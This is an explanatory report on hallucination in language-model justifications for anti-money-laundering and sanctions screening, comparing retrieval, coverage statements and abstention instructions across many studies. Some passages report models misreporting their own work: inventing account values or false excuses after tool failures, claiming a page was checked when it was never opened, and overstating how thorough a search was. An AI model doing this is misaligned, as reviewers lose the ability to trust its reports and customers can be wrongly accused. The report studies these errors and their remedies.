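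An escalated alert can lead to a suspicious activity report, which US financial institutions file with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. The report includes a narrative that explains who did what, when, where and how. This narrative is a longer version of the justification and contains more facts that could be wrong.

Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, first gave raw case data to general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were coherent in simple cases. In cases with several suspects and long transaction histories, the models invented interactions, transactions and notes, despite instructions not to add information. Checking and correcting the drafts used up all the time the models had saved.

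This is direct evidence of hallucination in compliance writing, but the researchers do not report how many drafts contained invented content. The hallucination rates they mention, which frequently exceed 20–30%, come from an earlier paper on language models in general, so they are not findings about suspicious activity reports.

Naik and colleagues then built a system that divides the work among specialised agents, including one that checks the finished draft. Six experienced investigators at a financial technology company rated its output on a scale from 1 to 5. The system averaged 3.52 for narrative completeness and 3.06 for efficiency gains, and received a 5 for spotting unusual locations.

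Naik and colleagues divided these ratings by five and presented them as percentages, which makes them easy to misread. The "61%" for time savings is a rating just above the middle of the scale, not a 61% reduction in working time. If every investigator had given the lowest possible rating, the result would still have been 20%. The "100%" for unusual locations means that the investigators gave the highest possible rating, although the researchers describe it as perfect accuracy.

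None of the ratings measures how many statements are false, so a draft could be rated complete and useful and still contain an invented transaction. The investigators' ratings also cover only the new system, not the general models, so it is unclear how much the specialised agents reduced invented content.

### What researchers have not measured

These gaps are typical of the field. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviews 49 sources on language models in fraud detection, content moderation and related work. None of the 18 sources on fraud and investigation measured calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A bank relies on calibration if it lets a model clear alerts only when the model's stated confidence is above a set level.

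None of the 18 sources clearly reported the time or cost of each decision either. Huyut's later test found typical response times of 1.4 to 9.4 seconds. It was also supposed to record costs, but the service's credit counter returned the same value on all 25,165 calls.

Gabani considers the integrity of explanations one of the areas with the weakest evidence. This covers whether retrieved evidence supports the reasons and whether a test could detect invented ones. An evaluation of 500 credit card fraud investigations is a partial exception, because it assessed the evidence and logic of each case. Only three of the 18 sources included evidence from reviewers or users. Gabani therefore proposes an experiment in which auditors inspect several kinds of machine-written reasons and researchers count how many fabrications the auditors catch.

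The survey also has limits. Gabani was the only person classifying the sources, stopped adding them to the counts in May 2026, and found little published work on traditional bank fraud. Banks may have better evidence that they keep private, partly because publishing it could help criminals.

None of the tests described here covers adverse media screening, the work for which Chernakov and colleagues built their pipeline.

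Torres and colleagues come closest to scoring individual claims in monitoring alerts. They measure how many of the cited evidence identifiers exist, and how many sentences cite evidence containing the names and figures in the sentence. These checks could still miss a serious error. The sentence "Peter Lindqvist was convicted in 2019" could pass if it cited the first news article, which contains both the name and the year.

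| Study | Data | What the researchers measured | Did they score the justification? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 AML Bench, reported by Randall | 79 monitoring alerts, 14 models | Agreement with analysts and adequacy of the record | Yes, the record as a whole |
| Huyut | Real sanctions lists, 12,200 synthetic customers | Listed persons cleared, innocent customers escalated, date assessments | Partly: the date assessment and its consistency with the decision |
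| He and colleagues | 11,846 real cases at TikTok Pay | Matches found and non-matches recognised | No, only the decision |
| Naik and colleagues | Drafts of suspicious activity reports, number not given | Investigators' ratings of accuracy and time saved | Partly: general ratings, with no count of false claims |
| Nitarach and colleagues | Synthetic transactions, 1,000 written answers | Right verdicts and the presence of expected terms | Partly: the wording, not whether the evidence supports it |
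| Torres and colleagues | Synthetic monitoring alerts | Whether citations exist and contain the names and figures mentioned | Yes, sentence by sentence, but not the full meaning |

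## Does retrieval reduce the errors?

Retrieval reduces some kinds of errors in justifications much more than others. A model that can look things up seldom has to invent a source, but it can still misreport a real one. In the closest comparison from compliance work, retrieval removed most citations of nonexistent evidence but only about half of the wrong numbers. Studies of legal research suggest a similar pattern.

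### Why retrieval should help

Retrieval should correct stale facts, such as the outdated answers that Kang and Liu found, because it can supply records newer than the model's training. It also supplies details that the model never learned. The web search test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) favours obscure people and things because models have often learned too little about them. In 2025, OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, on FActScore, which checks the claims in short biographies. Web access reduced the model's error rate from 3.7% to 1.0%. On two sets of questions about general topics, the error rates were already low without web access and fell only from 1.1% to 0.7% and from 1.4% to 0.8%. Most bank customers are less well known than the people in the biographies, who have Wikipedia pages, so retrieval could reduce errors more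 in screening, provided that the search finds the right person.

Retrieval should reduce invented references more than other errors. Without sources, a model has to compose a reference from its memory of what references look like. If the prompt contains numbered evidence, the model only has to copy a number, but it can still misinterpret the evidence it cites.

### Retrieval in monitoring alerts

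Torres and colleagues compared three versions of a system that reviews transaction monitoring alerts and decides whether to dismiss each one, keep monitoring or escalate. The first version gave the model only a summary of the alert and the transactions involved. The second also retrieved policy documents, the customer's record and similar past cases. The third added the researchers' counterfactual checks, which test for unfaithful reasons by changing a fact or removing a piece of evidence.

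The main source of alerts was SynthAML10, a public collection of 20,000 synthetic alerts and more than 16 million transactions, modelled on confidential data from the Danish bank Spar Nord. The researchers also used AMLSim, a simulator that generates transactions with known laundering patterns. Where the data had dates, they tested the system on the latest 20% of alerts and let it retrieve cases only from the earlier ones.

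| Measure | Definition | No retrieval | Retrieval | Retrieval and checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citation validity | Share of cited evidence identifiers that exist in the retrieved evidence | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Evidence support | Share of sentences whose cited evidence contains the names and figures they mention | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Numerical inconsistency | Rate of amounts, totals, thresholds or time sequences that conflict with the evidence | 11% | 6% | 3% |
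| Invented policy | Rate of claims that cite policy but have no basis in the policy documents | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| Response to removed evidence | How often the model stopped citing a removed item and adjusted its reasons or decision as expected | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Flip condition | Share of alerts for which the system found a small, plausible change that would alter the outcome | 28% | 41% | 58% |

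Retrieval accounted for nearly all of the improvement in citations, and the checks added only two points. The checks improved the response to removed evidence about as much as retrieval did. This is to be expected, because the third version runs the same kind of test on itself while it works.

The model's decisions also improved. It escalated 60% of the suspicious alerts without retrieval, 73% with it and 75% with the added checks. The share of its escalations that were correct rose from 31% to 49% and then 53%. A simple threshold rule escalated slightly more of the suspicious alerts (78%), but only 18% of its escalations were correct.

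### How far to trust these figures

The comparison exaggerates what retrieval does for citations. An identifier counts as valid only if it exists in the retrieved evidence, and the first version retrieved nothing, so it had little to cite except the alert and the transactions in its prompt. It was also bound to do badly on policy, because the researchers checked its claims against policy documents it had not been given.

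Any sensible bank would show a model the customer's record before asking it to justify a decision, so the useful comparison is between a model that searches for evidence and one that receives the whole file. The second option can be practical. In Huyut's test of sanctions alerts, the entire policy was 291 words long and fitted in the prompt.

Torres and colleagues also attached a verifier to all three versions. It rejected answers with non-existent citations or conflicting amounts and returned them to the model with the corrections needed. The scores therefore measure retrieval and checking together, and the verifier could do more once it had evidence to check against. In the second version, 4% of citations were still invalid, even though comparing identifiers with a list should catch every invalid one. The system may have stopped after a few failed corrections, which the researchers recommend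 to save time.

The evidence-support score is also lenient, because a sentence with the right names and figures can pass even if it calls a charge a conviction. Torres and colleagues defined a stricter measure, the share of sentences that introduce facts not found in any of the cited evidence. It would have been the closest to a hallucination rate, but they published no result for it.

The researchers describe one of their models as large and another as smaller and cheaper, but they name neither and do not say which one produced the scores. They give no margins of error and no count of the alerts in the final test, so the difference between 96% and 98% could be chance. They wrote the policy documents themselves, as short texts about typical warning signs. A real policy manual has exceptions, cross-references and outdated versions, which make the relevant rule harder to find.

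These faults make the measured size of the improvement unreliable. The finding that retrieval helps is more credible, because every measure improved and retrieval also helped in tests in other fields.

### Real sources, wrong claims

Legal research offers better evidence on this point, since a lawyer can check whether a cited case supports the claim. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues put the same 202 questions to three commercial tools that search legal databases before they answer and to GPT-4 without a database (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). They graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one in six questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third, while GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of them.

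Part of the difference between the tools came from how much they wrote. Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete answer or none to 62% of the questions, which left fewer opportunities for error, but only about a fifth of its responses were accurate. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, twice as long as Ask Practical Law AI's, so they contained more claims that could be wrong. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, with 65% of its responses correct. When the Westlaw and Practical Law tools answered, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

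LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations for Lexis+ AI. A link to a real document is a weak guarantee, because the document may not support the claim or may contradict it. In one answer, Westlaw's tool stated that a court had recognised a federal sentencing law as unconstitutional, when the defendant had made that argument and the court had rejected it. A screening model makes a similar mistake when it reports a prosecutor's accusation as a court's finding.

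Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case because they are harder to notice. A reader can find out that a case does not exist with a quick search, but has to read and understand a real case and compare it with the claim to see that it was misreported.

These tools are now obsolete, but newer models still make the same kind of error. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 950 deliberately difficult questions about law, research, medicine and programming. Most of the legal questions came from the 2024 study. Each question began a conversation of several turns, and the model had to cite sources for its factual claims. Outside programming, where citations are less common, a second model extracted the claims, fetched the sources and checked whether each source existed and whether it supported the claim.

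Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models available, hallucinated at a rate of about 60% without web search and just over 30% with it. Both conditions used the same model and opening questions, so this is better evidence for retrieval than a comparison between competing products. Unsupported claims remained common with search, however. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the right answers should not change over time.

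It is also harder to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the source exists. Fan and colleagues compared their automatic judge with two human readers on more than 120 claims. Its verdicts matched the readers' 97.0% of the time on whether sources existed, but only 87.9% of the time on their content. The two readers agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time.

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a study of court filings, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found the same gap in a different task. They first measured how often ChatGPT models invent legal citations. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a significantly higher rate than some earlier models. They then built a test of 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real legal briefs, and inserted errors for models to find.

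When GPT-5 could search legal databases and the web, it detected every invented case but only 84.0% of the real cases that were cited for something they did not establish. Across all types of error it detected 82.8%, nearly 20 percentage points more than without search. Its worst result was on wrong page references, where it detected only 18.2%, because free databases often omit the official page numbers. Retrieval can't supply information that the searched collection lacks. A bank would have the same problem if the only article about a court case were behind a paywall.

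### When the model already has the document

These results combine two kinds of error, failing to find the right document and misreporting the document that was found. Some tests isolate the second kind by giving the model the document at the start.

FACTS Grounding, one part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, gives models a text of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that requires a long answer. The texts come from fields such as finance, law and medicine, and the instructions forbid using knowledge from outside the text. Cheng and colleagues reported a top score of 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so about a quarter of its answers failed. GPT-5 scored 69.6%. By March 2026 the top score was 76.17%, for GPT-5.2, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

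Models with better knowledge were not always more accurate about a document. Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 13 points on questions answered from memory and by 20 points on questions that required web search. But it scored 5 points lower, at 69.0%, on FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers are faithful to a supplied document. A bank that chooses a model for its general ability might therefore get one that reports evidence less accurately.

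Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, found something similar with summaries. In late 2025 it asked models to summarise more than 7,700 articles without adding or inferring anything. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate of hallucinated summaries, at 3.3%. The rate was 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and above 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Rates were higher for long and technical articles, so giving a model an entire case file may lead to more hallucinations.

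A program decided which of these summaries contained hallucinations, and such programs make mistakes. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Vectara's researchers acknowledge the limitations of current detectors and propose another method, in which a language model judges new answers using examples that people have labelled.

Human graders checked the answers in *ESG-Bench* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the test closest to compliance work. Companies describe their environmental, social and governance practices in ESG reports, which many countries now require by law. The researchers gave 94 real reports to GPT-4o and asked it 270 questions, some phrased to make hallucination more likely. Two doctoral students with relevant training checked each answer against the report, and a third settled disagreements.

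The graders found 46.7% of the answers correct, 34.8% incomplete and 15.6% hallucinated. In 3.0% of cases, the model wrongly answered that the report did not contain the information. In screening, an incomplete answer might mention a charge and leave out the acquittal. A test that counted only false statements would miss such omissions in any model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

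Sun and colleagues also showed that training can reduce errors that retrieval can't. They tested Llama 3.2, a small open model, on 158 questions that the accompanying passage did not answer, and it made mistakes on 26. They then trained it on examples of identifying the topic, looking for relevant passages, and finally deciding whether the question has an answer before giving one. After training, it made one mistake. Its errors on 142 answerable questions also fell, from 46 to 11, so it had not simply learned to refuse.

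### One model, four error rates

Comparing all these percentages won't identify one true rate. For example, researchers tested GPT-5 in all four of the settings below, and its published rates differ by a factor of more than 30.

| Test | What the rate counts | GPT-5's rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, prepared factual questions with web access | False claims | 0.7% to 1.0% |
| OpenAI, real ChatGPT conversations with web access | False claims | 4.5% |
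| Vectara, summaries of supplied articles | Summaries that a detector marked as hallucinated | More than 10% |
| Cheng and colleagues, long answers from a supplied document | Answers that failed | 30.4% |

The first two rows differ mainly in the questions. Both come from the same company and the same version of the model, but real users ask about messier things than test designers do. The other rows also change the unit of counting, from single claims to whole texts. If a model gets 4.5% of its claims wrong and the errors are independent of each other, the chance that a justification with ten claims contains at least one error is

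1 − (1 − 0.045)¹⁰ ≈ 37%

The same model could therefore have an error rate of 4.5% or 37%, depending on whether researchers measure it per claim or per justification. Errors tend to cluster within justifications, which would lower the 37% figure.

The tests also define errors differently. Vectara treats a true statement as a violation of its instructions if the article does not contain it, whereas OpenAI's tests measure whether a claim is correct. Vectara also leaves refusals out of its calculation, so a model could improve its rate by declining to summarise difficult articles, although Vectara publishes the share of articles that each model summarised.

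Comparisons over time are just as unreliable. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on a third of the questions in 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 30% in the 2026 test by Fan and colleagues. These figures don't show how much the technology improved, because the first is a share of answers to single questions, while the second mostly counts claims in long conversations about obscure subjects.

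### The errors that fall most

Comparisons within one test avoid these problems, because only access to documents changes. Torres and colleagues found that retrieval without the counterfactual checks cut invalid citations by 89%, invented policy by 64%, sentences without matching evidence by 63% and numerical errors by 45%. The handicap of the version without retrieval especially inflates the first two figures. Numerical errors probably fell least because that version already had the transactions in its prompt, so retrieval added few new numbers.

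The legal studies suggest the same order without the same handicap. Access to a database makes it easy to avoid or detect citations of cases that don't exist, but it helps much less with correctly reporting what a real case established. None of these studies separately measured how much retrieval reduces the use of outdated facts. The reduction should be large whenever the search finds the newer document, since the model could not otherwise have known its contents.

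In the Lindqvist case, giving the model the bank's policy would probably stop it from inventing a "section 4.2". A further search might find the 2021 article about the dropped charges, if the model did not already have it. But the model misreported the May 2019 article despite having it, and retrieving it again would not fix that error.

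## Which errors remain after retrieval, and why?

A retrieval system can lose evidence at every step between the web and the model, often with no sign to the model that anything is missing. The model can then write a justification that agrees with every passage it received and is still wrong about the customer. Even with the right passages, it may fill gaps from memory, drop a qualifier or repeat a source's mistake. The research on these errors includes one study of adverse media screening, and the rest covers company filings, archives and general knowledge questions.

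### One adverse media system, step by step

Chernakov and colleagues describe their news screening pipeline in enough detail to show where evidence can go missing.

| Step | What the system does | What can be lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Looks up the name on Google and keeps the top ten results | An article in eleventh place, in another language or under another spelling |
| Download | Extracts the text of each page and drops pages that fail to load | An article on a slow or broken website |
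| Splitting | Cuts the text into chunks of 500 or 1,000 tokens with a 10% overlap | The link between an accusation and an acquittal further down |
| Selection | Passes the chunks closest to each question to the model | A relevant chunk worded differently from the question |
| Scoring | Asks three questions about each document and records a score and reasons | Doubts and qualifiers that a single number can't express |
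| Averaging | Averages each question's scores over all documents | One serious article among nine harmless ones |
| Verdict | Combines the scores and reasons into a final score with a summary | Details that the earlier reasons left out |

If one article scores 0.9 for risk and nine score zero, the average is 0.09. The final step also receives the individual scores and reasons, so the model can still pick out the serious article, but the published design doesn't require it to. The system logs pages it could not read and calculates the score without them, so a summary based on four pages can read the same as one based on ten.

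The researchers ran the pipeline with Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-Mini. Depending on the model, mean risk scores were 0.73 to 0.86 for sanctioned people, 0.06 to 0.09 for politically exposed persons, and 0.015 to 0.029 for prominent computer scientists, who served as harmless cases. People on regulatory watchlists averaged only 0.17 to 0.18, although these lists record warnings, fines and bans by financial regulators.

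That low score may be correct, since a small fine poses no great risk and the researchers had classed this group as moderate risk in advance. But missing evidence would produce the same score. A regulator's notice about a little-known broker may not reach the top ten results, and if it does, nine harmless pages may dilute it. A search for a sanctioned person is much more likely to bring up the sanctions, which the model may also remember from training. The researchers did not report how often the ten results included the regulator's action, a figure that could have separated these explanations.

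The computer scientists were also easy cases, because prolific academics have enough harmless pages to fill ten results. An ordinary customer who shares a name with a criminal would be a harder test. The paper gives no sample sizes. It lists justification quality, defined as whether the reasons reflect the documents and support the scores, as one of its measures but reports no result for it.

### Finding the evidence and using it

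In *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the error comes from search and how much from the model. They wrote 7,500 questions about filings by 43 companies with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In one test, they gave the models the right passages. In another, which used a sample of the questions, they gave the models the top five passages from a search. The table shows the share of fully correct answers in each test, with the search results taken from the best method for each type of question.

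| Question about | Human experts | GPT-5, right passages | GPT-5, retrieved passages | Qwen3-235B, right passages | Qwen3-235B, retrieved passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One filing | 92.4% | 43.0% | 26.2% | 39.9% | 23.8% |
| Several companies | 82.7% | 43.6% | 10.8% | 13.5% | 3.6% |
| One company over several years | 85.9% | 43.5% | 18.8% | 19.7% | 5.6% |

Fin-R1, a model trained for finance, scored highest on single filings when given the right passages, at 57.5%. With retrieved passages, it scored 10.8%.

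Jiang and colleagues conclude that search is the main bottleneck. The search returned none of the right passages for 75.44% of the questions that compared companies. For 57.6% of the questions about several companies, it missed at least one company.

Poor search explains some of the failures, but not most of them. GPT-5 fell short on 89% of the comparison questions with retrieved passages and on 56% with the right ones, so perfect search would have removed about 33 percentage points. This difference is approximate because GPT-5 could also search the web in the test with retrieved passages, and the test with the right passages left out questions that needed more than five passages. Many of the remaining failures were incomplete answers, but 29% of GPT-5's comparison answers contained factual errors even with the right passages.

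One model found the correct figures, 70% and 65%, in a company's filings but assigned each to the wrong year. A screening model that swapped the dates of a conviction and a successful appeal would wrongly report that the conviction still stands.

The type of search also matters. When a question in *Fin-RATE* concerned several years, keyword search found passages from the right year 94.3% of the time, while search by embeddings did so 74.7% of the time. Embeddings were better at finding evidence about several companies. Chernakov and colleagues select chunks by embeddings alone, which may be a poor choice for exact details such as dates and case numbers. Simply merging the two methods does not solve the problem, because the merged search found less than either method alone on two of *Fin-RATE*'s three types of question.

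### "No adverse information found"

No document can support a statement that a search found nothing, because the statement is about documents the search did not return. The model could write it after a thorough search, a failed one or one in the wrong language. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes to label each required item of evidence as found, searched for without a match, unavailable because the lookup failed, or out of date. Unless every item is labelled as found, the model must decline to answer, or escalate the case and name what is missing. A search without a match counts as proof of absence only if the source's coverage is broad enough.

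Such labels make a large difference when a lookup fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as account balances. The model had to fetch them with a tool that never returned a usable value. When the tool reported an error, the model reported the failure every time. When the tool reported success but returned a blacked-out value, 45.3% of the answers were dishonest: the model presented a value it did not have or gave a false excuse for withholding it. For empty results, the rate was 8.1%. When the researchers required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, the overall rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%.

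A search engine usually returns the closest pages it has, even if none answers the question. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the relevant Wikipedia articles from a search index and put 557 questions to several models. On average, two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on 24.4% of these unanswerable questions. When the search tool returned a message that it had found nothing reliable, they abstained on 83.7%, and their rate of wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%.

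The stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly answered from memory despite the message, abstaining on just 3.2% of the questions. An instruction at the start of the conversation raised that rate to only 17.3%.

Using the message also requires knowing when a search has failed. The researchers knew because they had removed the articles, but a bank's search tool would have to estimate whether a search had failed. For one of the Qwen models, a simple detector identified 16% of the failures on one set of questions and 37% on the other. A language model used as the detector identified 61% and 71%, but it also labelled about a third of the successful searches as failures.

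Some errors remain because the query is poorly worded or because software can change it unnoticed. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes a model that searched a register of clinical trials for "FDAAA 801 violations" and found nothing, because the register uses the term "FDAAA 801". *SilentProbe* (2026) describes search services that discard a filter and return a longer, plausible list. In screening, discarding a date-of-birth filter would add people with other dates of birth to the results.

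The best-supported remedy is a coverage statement, a short account of what the search did and did not cover. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive. One of its tools reported searching the full text of a document when it had read only the first million characters. Three models that received this report overstated the search in every answer. When the tool stated its limit, they overstated the search in 8% of answers. Three models were also tested as checkers, each judging 30 false answers that covered three kinds of missing information. They accepted every answer when the tool reports had the original wording and rejected every one when the reports had the complete wording. Some of the new wording also included instructions for handling the limits, so the disclosure alone may have had a smaller effect.

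For Lindqvist, a coverage statement might read "Google, English only, one spelling of the name; eight of ten pages opened". A reader would see that this search could miss a court case in Malmö, which would be reported mostly in Swedish newspapers. Chernakov and colleagues also searched only English-language sources, which they list as a limitation of their system. None of the studies here measured how much searching in several languages would add. Huyut's sanctions test indirectly supports searching under several spellings, since name-matching software missed nearly a third of the Arabic names in Turkish spelling.

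Software should write the coverage statement from a log, because a model can describe a search it never made. In *GroundEval*, Flynt (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro whether a certain internal page existed at a simulated company. The model answered no and named another page instead. Two other models, which saw only the question and the answer, rated the answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1. The log showed that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had never opened the page it was asked about. A log won't prevent such an error, but it lets simple software detect that a required search is missing.

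### Passages that answer only part of the question

Relevant search results can also mislead. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of passages sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. The May 2019 article is sufficient to establish that prosecutors charged a Peter Lindqvist, but not how the case ended.

Passages made the models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of the questions without passages and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is welcome because the passages helped the models answer more questions correctly, but wrong answers could increase too. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Gemma, a smaller open model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without passages and 66.1%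 with insufficient ones. They suggest that any relevant text raises a model's confidence, whether or not it answers the question.

When the passages were insufficient, the models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly by drawing on memory, making inferences or guessing. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against blocking all answers in these cases. The case for blocking is stronger in screening, because a claim about a customer needs support even if it is correct.

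Their remedy combines an automatic check for sufficiency with the model's stated confidence. The check agreed with human judgments on 93% of 115 examples. Among the questions the models answered, the combination raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%. A newer Google product uses the check to send the system back to search for whatever is missing. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, report that the product improves accuracy by up to 34% over ordinary retrieval. The product also plans and rewrites its searches, so it is unclear how much the check contributes.

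A simple instruction can also greatly reduce unsupported claims. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two models reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. A one-sentence instruction to answer only from the material and say what it did not cover reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. The pilot used only 30 cases.

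In the test by Chandradevan and colleagues, a similar instruction raised abstention by Haiku and the Qwen models only from 24.4% to 32.3%, possibly because those models ran their own searches and could always find something that resembled an answer. The form of the reply may matter too. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) made three small models fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain". When instructed to abstain if the evidence fell short, they answered at most 3% of the questions whose answer was missing. This result and that of Sethi and colleagues suggest that a screening form should have both a field for missing evidence and an instruction to report it.

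### When memory overrides the source

A model may also be given the right document and still contradict it with something learned in training. For example, it might write that a businessman is sanctioned, based on its training data, when a recent retrieved record shows that he was removed from the list.

Estimates of how often models keep to their memory when a text contradicts it vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two well-known experiments. In the first, researchers swapped a name in a passage, and models kept to their memory 47% of the time. In the second, the contradictory text was fluent and coherent, and models followed it 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the text.

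The remaining errors also depend on how well the model knows the subject. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) summarises research in which models relied on memory for well-known facts and followed the documents when they were less confident. In screening, memory is therefore most likely to override retrieved documents when the subject is a famous politician or oligarch. For an obscure customer such as Lindqvist, the model will probably follow whatever the search returns, right or wrong.

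Searching can even cause a model to miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested search agents, which are models that run their own searches, after removing every document that supported the right answer. All of them did worse than they had without searching.

Mohammadi's added sentence is the obvious remedy, and it worked on two fairly small models. The results for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 suggest that it may work less well on strong models, which know more. These two models answered 39% of the unanswerable questions correctly without a supporting passage, so relying on memory often gave them the right answer. But a compliance file needs a source for each claim, and a reviewer cannot check a model's memory.

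### Lost qualifiers and later outcomes

After Mohammadi told the models to keep to the material, most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the material's certainty. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "no", and a score that "most" courses required became the required score. Using a stronger model as judge, Mohammadi found unsupported additions in 17% of Haiku's answers and 19% of Llama's to the parts of questions that the material covered. In compliance screening, the same kind of error can turn a prosecutor's allegation into a statement of fact.

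Splitting text into chunks can remove a qualifier before the text reaches the model. With chunks of 1,000 tokens and a 10% overlap, neighbouring chunks share only about 100 tokens, or a few sentences. An article may describe an accusation at the top and mention the acquittal near the end, so the two can fall in different chunks. The pipeline of Chernakov and colleagues includes a question about how negative the description is, and the accusation will probably match that question better than the acquittal does. If only the accusation is retrieved, the model can report it accurately but still omit the acquittal.

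Most news reports are short enough to pass to the model whole, which would avoid this loss, though the model could still overlook the sentence. If the outcome appears in a different article, the system needs a second search for it, with words such as "acquitted", "appeal" or "charges dropped".

Models don't reliably run such searches unprompted. *BlindToChange* (2026) examines cases in which models missed that somebody had died or left office. In some, the model had not searched at all. In others, it had searched only for something indirectly related, such as the members of a committee instead of the senator's own seat. A bank can make the second search a fixed step and log it, though none of these studies tested this on court outcomes.

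Dates help readers see which report came last. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that their system treats old and new articles alike, and suggest giving older ones less weight. That would reduce the effect of old convictions as well as old accusations, so showing the date beside each claim seems safer. The software should also mark a record as out of date where it can. In the test by Sethi and colleagues, 18.6% of the answers were dishonest when the tool returned outdated or expired information without warning.

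### When the source itself is wrong

All the remedies so far assume that the sources are accurate. A newspaper may have confused two people, a website may never have corrected an early report, and a publisher may have removed an article. Favourable pages published to improve someone's reputation can also push critical reports out of the first ten search results. Chernakov and colleagues note that the rankings are largely outside their control.

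Instructions to abstain offer little protection against false articles, because a false article can still contain enough information to answer the question. Setiawan took passages that answered a question and replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, for instance by changing a singer's name. The three models, which had almost always abstained when the answer was missing, answered 41.6% of these questions. They repeated the false answer in 63% of their responses and gave the correct one in only 3%. The models were small, and larger ones might detect more of the false answers.

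Setiawan also asked each model the same question without documents and rejected the answer if the two replies conflicted. This reduced the rate from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also rejected many correct answers. The check would rarely help with bank customers, because if the model has no information about the person to compare with the article, Setiawan's method accepts the answer based on the article.

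A bank can instead look for a second source that does not depend on the first, such as a court register. Ten news sites that reprint one agency report are one source, so the justification should name the original publisher as well as the date. The bank should also save a copy of each page. Chernakov and colleagues store search results to make their tests repeatable, and the same practice would let a reviewer see the text the model was given even if the publisher later corrects or deletes it. None of these studies measured how many false claims these steps would prevent.

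## What if the source is accurate but describes someone else?

A justification can report a news article correctly and still accuse the wrong person. Suppose the bank's model had written that prosecutors charged Peter Lindqvist in May 2019 with a $2.4 million invoice fraud, and had cited the article. A reviewer who opened the article would find all of these details and accept the claim as supported. But the bank needs to know whether the man charged is its customer. The justification depends on this match, which the model never stated and no source supports.

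The ages count heavily against that claim. The customer was born on 14 March 1971, so he was 48 in May 2019, but the article gives the accused man's age as 39. Newspapers sometimes get ages wrong or give a person's age at the time of the offence. However, the customer was last 39 in March 2011, so if the article gave his age at the time of the fraud, prosecutors must have brought the charge more than eight years later.

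A wider search may not help. Chernakov and colleagues point out that a common name may match thousands of people, so more results can mean more articles about namesakes.

### The same mistake before language models

TransUnion, an American credit bureau, made this mistake with much simpler software. It sold businesses a service that checked customers against the US Treasury's sanctions list. According to the US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the software compared only first and last names, although thousands of law-abiding Americans share both with someone on the list. When the names matched, TransUnion marked the customer's credit report as a "potential match".

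The practice came to light in 2011, when Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). His lawsuit grew to cover 8,185 people, but TransUnion was shown to have sent the alerts of only 1,853 of them to third parties, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021). The Supreme Court decided that the others had no right to damages, overturning most of a $40 million judgment. The alerts were literally true, since the names matched, but comparing birth dates would presumably have ruled out many of the matches.

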